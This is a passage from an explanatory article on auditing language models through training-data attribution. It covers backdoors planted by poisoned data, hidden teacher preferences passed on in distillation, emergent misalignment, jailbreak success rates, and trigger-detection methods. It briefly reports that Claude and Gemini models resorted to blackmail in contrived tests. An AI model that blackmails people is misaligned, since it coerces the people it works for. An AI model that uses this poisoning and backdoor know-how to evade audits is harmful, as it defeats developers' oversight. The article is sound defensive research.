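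Their explanation is that poisoned data alone leaves the cause of the trait ambiguous. Every poisoned prompt contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the student could associate German with either. They model this with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. If the full trait has size 1, the student chooses a contribution t from the task and a contribution m from the trigger by minimising

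n_p (1 − t − m)² + q n_c t² + a t² + c m²

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned task. The constants a and c set the penalties. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because the network represents the task much more strongly than it represents a single name and needs only a small change to use the task representation.

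With no clean data, the cheapest solution attributes nearly everything to the task. For a = 50 and c = 1,500, which they chose for illustration, the task's contribution is 30 times the trigger's. Ordinary questions contain no number lists, so this association has no effect on them and the student answers in English. Each clean example shows the task without the trait, which makes a large t costly and shifts the association to the trigger. The expected contribution of the trigger is

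m = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

With 5,000 poisoned examples and perfectly matched clean data, this gives:

| Clean examples | Share of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 |

The formula matches the general shape of the results but not every result. It predicts almost no effect from poisoned data alone, however much there is, but another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. The language-model experiments used only two small models and data that the researchers constructed, and none covered pretraining.

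An attribution score therefore measures an example's effect within a particular dataset. Deleting the 5,000 poisoned lists from the mixture would presumably remove the entire backdoor, but deleting them from the poison-only dataset would not change how often the student answers in German. A developer who tests a supplier's data by training on it alone could find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by combining it with clean data. Clarke and colleagues warn that auditing or filtering data in isolation can miss such effects.

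The clean examples are causes of the backdoor too, because it doesn't form without them. In the regression model, the influence of one perfectly matched clean example divided by that of one poisoned example is

(n_p / (a + n_c))²

With 5,000 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones, a poisoned example has about 400 times as much influence as a clean one. With 5,000 of each, the two have almost equal influence, and with only 1,000 clean examples, a clean one has about 23 times as much influence as a poisoned one. An accurate attribution method could therefore rank clean examples above poisoned ones. Deleting those clean examples might remove the backdoor, but the poisoned examples would remain in the dataset and could restore it when the developer adds similar clean data.

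### Traits spread across ordinary responses

In some datasets, no trigger phrase or single suspicious document reveals the source of a behaviour. This can happen in distillation, where a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's responses. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* (2026) that a student can inherit unwanted traits from its teacher even after the developer filters out the responses that obviously display them.

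Researchers tested ways of tracing such traits on Phantom Transfer, an attack in which a student model picks up a teacher model's hidden preference from answers to ordinary prompts, even though the answers don't openly mention it. The attack comes with both poisoned and clean responses, so the researchers could check their results.

Their method for finding an unknown trait, GradDiff, is unsupervised, so it needs no description of the trait in advance. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, describes tests with hidden preferences for Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. GradDiff returned US politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling as themes. A competing method, ActDiff, returned themes less clearly connected to the preferences. The names suggest that GradDiff compares gradients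 and ActDiff compares the model's internal activations.

These themes don't identify the exact person, religion or country, but an investigator could use them as a query. The next step is to find the responses that matter most. Rosser and colleagues introduced SwapMagic to do this by selecting poisoned responses to replace with their clean counterparts. It appears to build on MAGIC, the method that differentiates through the whole training run.

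MAGIC ranks responses by the effect of deleting them, which can differ from the effect of replacing them. Suppose one poisoned response contributes 5 to the unwanted behaviour and its clean counterpart contributes 4.8, perhaps because both discuss the same subject. Replacing it reduces the behaviour by only 0.2. Another response contributes 2 and its counterpart contributes −1, so replacing that one reduces the behaviour by 3. The first response would rank higher for deletion, even though replacing the second would reduce the behaviour more.

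Barlark gives the following mention rates after 1% of the poisoned responses were replaced. The mention rate is apparently the share of the student's answers that mention the teacher's preferred subject, and it was 63% before the replacement. Barlark's account is second-hand, so the exact figures are less certain.

| How the researchers chose the responses | Mention rate after replacement |
|---|---|
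| SwapMagic | 31% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| Language model acting as a judge | 54% |
| Random choice | 61% |

SwapMagic halved the mention rate by changing just 40 of the 4,000 poisoned responses, or 1%. MAGIC achieved about four-fifths of that reduction, which suggests that most of the benefit came from tracing effects through training and less from accounting for the replacement. The language-model judge did only a little better than random choice. Rosser and colleagues say that such judges can work well when the documents make the behaviour obvious, but these responses did not.

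In the reverse test, the researchers started with clean responses and replaced half of them with poisoned ones. According to Barlark, a random half produced a mention rate of 0%, while the half that SwapMagic chose produced 66%, slightly more than the full poisoned set. If every poisoned response had contributed equally and the contributions had added up, a random half should have produced roughly 30%, so the effect depends on which responses appear together.

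Replacing responses generally worked better than deleting them. Even random replacement helped, so some of the benefit came from adding clean data. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a similar difference in a version of Google's Gemini trained only on example responses. This model sometimes confused dates, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher model's responses with a different teacher's removed these behaviours, but deleting the prompts did not.

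Redundancy could explain this, because the remaining responses can still teach the trait after a deletion, while a replacement also supplies evidence against the trait. But a successful replacement doesn't prove that the original responses caused the trait, for the same reason that rewriting examples didn't prove causation in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Engels and Nanda say they still don't know exactly which data carries these behaviours past a filter.

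SwapMagic is not yet a practical tool for large models. By Barlark's account, Rosser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods were slow and expensive to run and may be hard to apply to frontier models. They also call Phantom Transfer unrealistically favourable, because it makes the effect of changing the training data unusually easy to estimate. Their preliminary results in more realistic settings were negative, and they did not have time to develop the methods further. A developer would also need a clean counterpart for each suspect response. Another teacher could write these, but the developer would need to trust that it doesn't have the same trait.

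## How can attribution be used to audit a large model after training?

An audit starts with something a model does wrong and ends with a change to the training data that fixes it. The experiments in earlier sections tested parts of this work separately. A full audit would take these steps:

1. Collect outputs that show the bad behaviour.
2. Find or write a good output for each of the same prompts, as a contrast.
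3. Score the training data by its influence on the bad outputs minus its influence on the good ones.
4. Read the top-ranked examples and look for what they have in common.
5. Remove those examples, or replace their responses.
6. Retrain the model and measure the behaviour again.
7. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen examples, and compare.

A training run with randomly chosen examples removed is useful because random removal also changes a model. In one experiment described below, deleting a random fifth of the data raised one model's vulnerability to an attack from 47.7% to 52.0% and lowered another's from 11.7% to 9.7%.

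The first step can also take work, because one strange reply may be a fluke. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) automates this step with a tool called SURF. An auditor describes a type of failure in words. SURF combines prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian", into new prompts, has a language model grade the replies, and then uses the features behind the worst replies more often. For example, it found that when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 called the sum incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Murray and colleagues reworded each prompt they found 20 times and sampled 100 replies to each version. Most types of failure still occurred in tens of percent of the replies, so they were stable enough to trace.

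### Scoring a million examples

*Follow the Gradient* covers more of these steps than most published work. Reddy and colleagues looked for examples that weaken safety in Tulu 3, a public set of 939,343 prompts and responses for turning raw language models into assistants. Their scoring method, SimpleLoRIF, keeps LoRIF's compression, which reduces each layer's gradient to one column u and one row v. The score of a training example z for a query q is

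score(z, q) = Σ (u_z · u_q)(v_z · v_q)

where the sum runs over layers. A positive score means that training on z moves the weights in a direction that also makes q more likely.

SimpleLoRIF leaves out LoRIF's correction for curvature, so its score is plain gradient similarity. It also computes gradients only for the model's last four transformer blocks, the repeated units that make up a language model. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, so it can stop after those four.

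Reddy and colleagues drop the curvature on the grounds that they need only a ranking, not accurate effect sizes. That argument is weak because the curvature can change the ranking. In *LoRIF*'s tests, plain gradient similarity scored far lower on LDS, which depends only on ranks, than methods that kept the curvature.

They chose the number of blocks by testing how well gradients predicted which maths questions a model would start answering correctly after training. Two blocks gave an AUROC of 0.65, four gave 0.684, and six or eight added little, so even the best result was modest.

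The run over Tulu 3 took only about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, partly because Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients on Qwen 3 0.6B, a smaller model than any they later trained.

### Emergent misalignment

They first tested the method on emergent misalignment, a behaviour with a known source. It occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations that weren't about programming. A text search for the bad advice would find nothing, because the training data contains only code.

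Reddy and colleagues studied two models with this problem, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral. They asked each model non-coding questions, kept the clearly harmful answers as queries, and scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. The table shows how well the scores separated the two kinds of code.

| Model that supplied the gradients | AUROC before insecure-code training | AUROC after |
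|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |

After fine-tuning, the scores separated the two kinds of code well for Mistral, but Qwen's AUROC was too low to be much use for identifying individual examples. The signal also depended on the model. When the fine-tuned Qwen processed Mistral's harmful answers, the AUROC fell to 0.247, so the secure code usually scored higher.

The comparison is flawed because the misaligned models had trained on the insecure code but not on the secure code. The scores may partly reflect whether a model had seen the text in training, which would also help to explain why the gap was larger after fine-tuning. In a real audit, the model has trained on all the candidates, so a stronger test would train a model on both kinds of code and then try to tell them apart. The experiment also did not include removing any data or retraining.

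### SafeTulu

In the second experiment, Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe replies from SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers, as queries. They grouped these replies into clusters, scored each Tulu 3 example against the clusters, and removed the 20% with the highest scores, or about 188,000 examples. They call the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

They then fine-tuned four models on SafeTulu, with three random seeds each, and attacked them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). This attack searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

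| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Without a random 20% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Without the 20% that a language-model judge rated least safe | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Without the top 20% from an earlier gradient filter | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

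SafeTulu did best in every column. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is the relative fall for Qwen from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. SafeTulu also gave the lowest success rates for ActorBreaker, an attack that gradually builds up to a harmful request over a conversation, although the falls were smaller, at 3 to 7 points. Scores on general knowledge, maths and coding mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

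Removing a fifth of the data is a large and imprecise intervention. The deletions in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* covered only 2.5% of the data and had little more effect than random ones. They may have left enough similar examples to sustain the behaviour.

The size of the deletion also affects the comparison with the judge. Reddy and colleagues varied it for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Share of Tulu 3 removed | GCG success, judge | GCG success, SimpleLoRIF |
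|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

With 5% or 10% of the data removed, the two methods are too close to separate, given standard errors of 1 to 2 points. At 20% the gap is almost 9 points, but by then the judge had probably already removed every example it graded as unsafe. It graded each example from 0 to 5 for safety, and ties at the cut-off were broken at random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of seven very different subsets, including maths, code and tables, as random tie-breaking would. If so, the judge's grades determined the removal of only about 5% of Tulu 3, and nearly three-quarters of what it removed was chosen at random. SimpleLoRIF still does better when each method uses its best setting, with 30.3% against 35.0%.

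In one set of maths problems, error messages from failed Python code were 1.71 times as frequent in the removed examples as in those that stayed. In another set, simple arithmetic told as a story was over-represented among the removed examples. Reddy and colleagues propose that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately, but they call these patterns suggestive. A direct test would be to remove only the examples with error messages and retrain.

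The filter also removed about 40% of WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, the parts of Tulu 3 that deal with harmful requests. One removed example was a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. Gradients apparently reflected the subject of a conversation as well as whether the model complied. Contrasting unsafe replies with safe ones should cancel out the effect of the subject, but SafeTulu skipped that step. The earlier gradient filter in the table contrasted safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts and did worse, but it differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not show whether contrast would help SimpleLoRIF.

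Nobody planted the examples that SafeTulu leaves out. This kind of audit looks for data with a harmful effect, intended or not, and ordinary data can have a large harmful effect. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), who designed the earlier filter, fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Attacks on the model then succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples.

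SafeTulu is closer to a filter for future training data than an audit of an existing model. Its queries came from a public dataset and its gradients from a small unrelated model, so the scores can't be used to explain why any particular trained model fails. Reddy and colleagues suggest screening a new dataset with the method before adding it to a training mixture. Screening it alone could miss combined effects such as homeopathic learning, in which poisoned data produced a backdoor only when mixed with clean data.

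### Tracing a concept instead of an output

A query made from a particular reply also reflects that reply's subject matter. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, starts from a concept instead. As a language model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can find a direction along which, say, malicious text differs from ordinary text. Concept Influence replaces the query's gradient with the gradient for that direction, then calculates the influence score as usual.

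For example, suppose a model has one weight for malice and one for tax, and a malicious reply about tax has the gradient (1, 5). A harmless tax guide has the gradient (0, 1), and a malicious opinion on another subject has (2, 0). If the query is the reply's full gradient, the dot product gives the tax guide a score of 5 and the malicious opinion a score of 2. If the query is only the malice direction, (1, 0), the guide scores 0 and the opinion still scores 2.

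The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on malicious opinions. For a reply about violent revenge, standard influence functions gave high ranks to text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking because the prompt had mentioned them. Concept Influence instead gave high ranks to text about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

The researchers also retrained models on selected data. Fine-tuning on a full set of insecure code gave a score of about 1% for "evil" behaviour, while fine-tuning on only the most influential part gave about 10%. This shows that the selected examples can produce the behaviour, but an auditor also needs to know whether removing them prevents it. According to FAR.AI's summary, Concept Influence consistently beat standard influence functions in removal tests on four datasets. Kowal and colleagues are more cautious in the paper's abstract,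 where they describe the performance of Concept Influence and its faster approximations as comparable to that of standard influence functions.

Those approximations don't need gradients. One of them, Vector Filter, runs each training example through the model and measures how strongly it activates the concept's direction. It is more than 20 times as fast and works on the model before fine-tuning, so a developer can screen data in advance. On OASST1, a real collection of assistant conversations, a model trained on only the 5% of examples that scored safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all the data, and gave fewer harmful replies.

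The approximations become less accurate when the training data is very different from the situations where the behaviour appears. For example, training on insecure code can lead a model to give malicious advice, so an auditor investigating emergent misalignment may still need gradients. The auditor usually also needs to know which concept to look for.

### Averaging scores over categories

Scores for single documents are noisy, but averaging them can give steadier results. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sorted the pretraining data of OLMo3-7B, an open model, by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gave 576 categories, such as questions and answers about social life. They sampled 10,000 documents from each non-empty category, scored them with TrackStar, and averaged the scores within each category.

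If the errors in the scores are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the typical error 100 times smaller. It does not remove an error that affects all the documents in the same way, such as TrackStar's bias toward very short texts.

The queries were questions from four standard tests of reasoning and knowledge in social and scientific subjects. The pattern of influence for social reasoning had correlations of at most 0.22 with the other three patterns, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Unexpectedly, the category that most strongly supported social reasoning was customer-support text about literature.

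Retraining a model of this size would take too much compute, so the researchers used approximate unlearning. For each topic, they made the model forget either the documents selected using attribution or random documents on the same topic. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it forgot the selected documents.

| Test | Extra loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 1.60 |
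| Scientific knowledge | 0.20 |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 |
| Scientific reasoning | −0.26 |

Only the first result clearly supports the attribution scores. For scientific reasoning, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage. The same-topic control makes the first result more convincing because it rules out the possibility that forgetting anything about literature would have had the same effect.

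This approach could help an auditor decide which kinds of data to examine, but it is unsuitable for finding a small attack. The categories contain about 1.9 million documents on average. If a category of that size held 250 poisoned documents, a sample of 10,000 would include only one or two of them, too few to noticeably change the average score. The study also took about 37,000 GPU hours.

Developers usually make decisions about whole categories of data, though. *GRASP* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution methods at that level, by whether they correctly predict which slices of a corpus are most useful, as measured by retraining without them.

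### Investigations of production models

AI companies have published little about using gradient-based attribution on the models they sell. The 2023 work by Grosse and colleagues came from Anthropic, but it was a research study. Two later investigations of production models relied on other evidence.

OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the words, and found that the reward for sounding nerdy was higher for outputs with them in 76.2% of the datasets. It also searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the words, probably because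 it had reused outputs from earlier models.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out training data containing the words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the company instead instructed it to avoid goblins. Scoring the fine-tuning examples might have led the investigators to the same texts mentioning goblins, but the problem came from a reward rather than a training example.

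Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. They considered whether the safety training had rewarded such behaviour, other training had caused it, or the safety training had a gap. They trained models on different data, measured the results, and concluded that a gap was largely responsible, because most of the safety data consisted of ordinary chats that did not show a model using tools on its own. In one comparison, adding 3 million tokens of advice on ethical dilemmas worked as well as adding about 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests.

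Attribution scores only the examples in the training data, so it cannot identify a missing one. It might find the fiction about hostile AI that Kutasov and colleagues think Claude fell back on. Deleting those stories is one possible repair, but the researchers got good results by adding data.

Murray and colleagues' second tool, TURF, traces failures without gradients. It looks for a feature of the prompt that appears with the same behaviour in the training data. They used it on a model trained on Tulu 3, then changed the data to test whether the pattern they found had caused the failures. Anyone considering a gradient-based audit could try this kind of search first.

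The table compares four of these investigations with the steps of a full audit.

| Investigation | Bad outputs | Contrast | How it selected data | Test of the cause | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Reddy and colleagues | The model's own | None | Gradient similarity | None | None |
| SafeTulu, Reddy and colleagues | From a public dataset | None | Gradient similarity | Removal, then training new models | Yes |
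| Capability Provenance, Matlin and colleagues | None, since the queries were test questions | Other tests | TrackStar, averaged by category | Approximate unlearning | Yes, within the same topic |
| Goblins, OpenAI | From production | Outputs without the words | Reward comparison and word search | No controlled retraining reported | None reported |

### Auditing without the training data

All of these investigators had the training data or a public dataset. Outsiders usually have neither for a commercial model. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts such as the sources and owners of their datasets and the number and types of data points, as Johnston explains in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*. In Europe, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) covers Claude Opus 5. An auditor can learn from such disclosures where data came from,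 but they don't include documents to score.

An outsider could gather documents that the model might have seen and rank them by how well each supports a given answer. *DataDignity*, by Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, studies how to do this ranking. Its test uses 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles so that the true source of each fact is known. But a document can support an answer without having caused it, and the real source may not be among those gathered.

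In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) study whether an auditor with only a model's weights can find a backdoor's trigger. The auditor knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For example, some stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains "pls", and others become negative whenever a particular person comes up.

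Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. They found strings that made the model misbehave, but these were general jailbreaks. A simpler method added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the attack succeeded. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

However, the researchers had put the correct trigger in the list of candidates, so the test shows that an auditor could recognise the trigger once they tried it, but not that they would think to try it. Trying every single token in a model's vocabulary may be practical, but a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens has 576 million ordered pairs, and "the year is 2027" is longer than two tokens. Hughes and colleagues add that poisoned models were often unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could warn an auditor even if they never find the trigger.

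Some attacks have no trigger and instead affect a whole task, such as by inserting the same name into every poem. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes a way to find them that needs only the outputs and word probabilities of a fine-tuned model and its base model. The method picks the three tasks where the two models' predictions differ most, then looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies to a task and in none of the base model's. The researchers tested it on 216 poisoned models and report effective detection with few false alarms on clean ones. The method can find the poison only if the affected task is on the auditor's list of tasks to check, which had 141 entries in these tests.

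These methods can show that a model is poisoned and produce bad outputs for the first step of an audit. Tracing those outputs to particular examples then requires access to the training data.

### Training a model to report its sources

A developer can also prepare for an audit during training. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, give each dataset a tag and train the model on two versions of every example. One version is ordinary. In the other, a special debug token comes before the prompt and the dataset's tag comes after the response. The training loss is

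loss = L(response | prompt) + β L(response and tag | debug token and prompt)

where β sets the importance of the second version. The finished model answers normally unless the developer adds the debug token, in which case it also names a dataset. This works like a deliberate backdoor, with the debug token as its trigger.

The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, on subjects ranging from medical questions to dangerous knowledge. The table shows how often each method correctly named the dataset a new example came from, averaged over the five.

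| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Separate 1-billion-parameter classifier | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Word overlap with the training data | 94.4% | 94.2% |

DebugLM needs no separate search, but the other two rows suggest that the test was easy. The datasets are so different that comparing words is nearly enough to tell them apart. DebugLM may therefore be recognising the subject of a question without tracing what caused the answer. A more direct test would be to remove one dataset, retrain, and check whether the behaviours with its tag disappear.

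When the researchers converted two of the datasets to multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers, DebugLM's accuracy stayed high while the other methods' accuracy fell sharply. This rules out the possibility that DebugLM simply depends on writing style. But the other methods had only the one-letter response to work from, while DebugLM also had the question.

The tags can also limit the damage from a bad dataset until the developer can retrain. If the developer puts a dataset's tag after the debug token, the model refuses nearly all requests related to that dataset and almost no others. But a tag covers a whole dataset, so it would not distinguish 250 poisoned documents from the clean ones around them. A developer who gave each supplier a separate tag could narrow the search to one supplier's data, then score each document in it.
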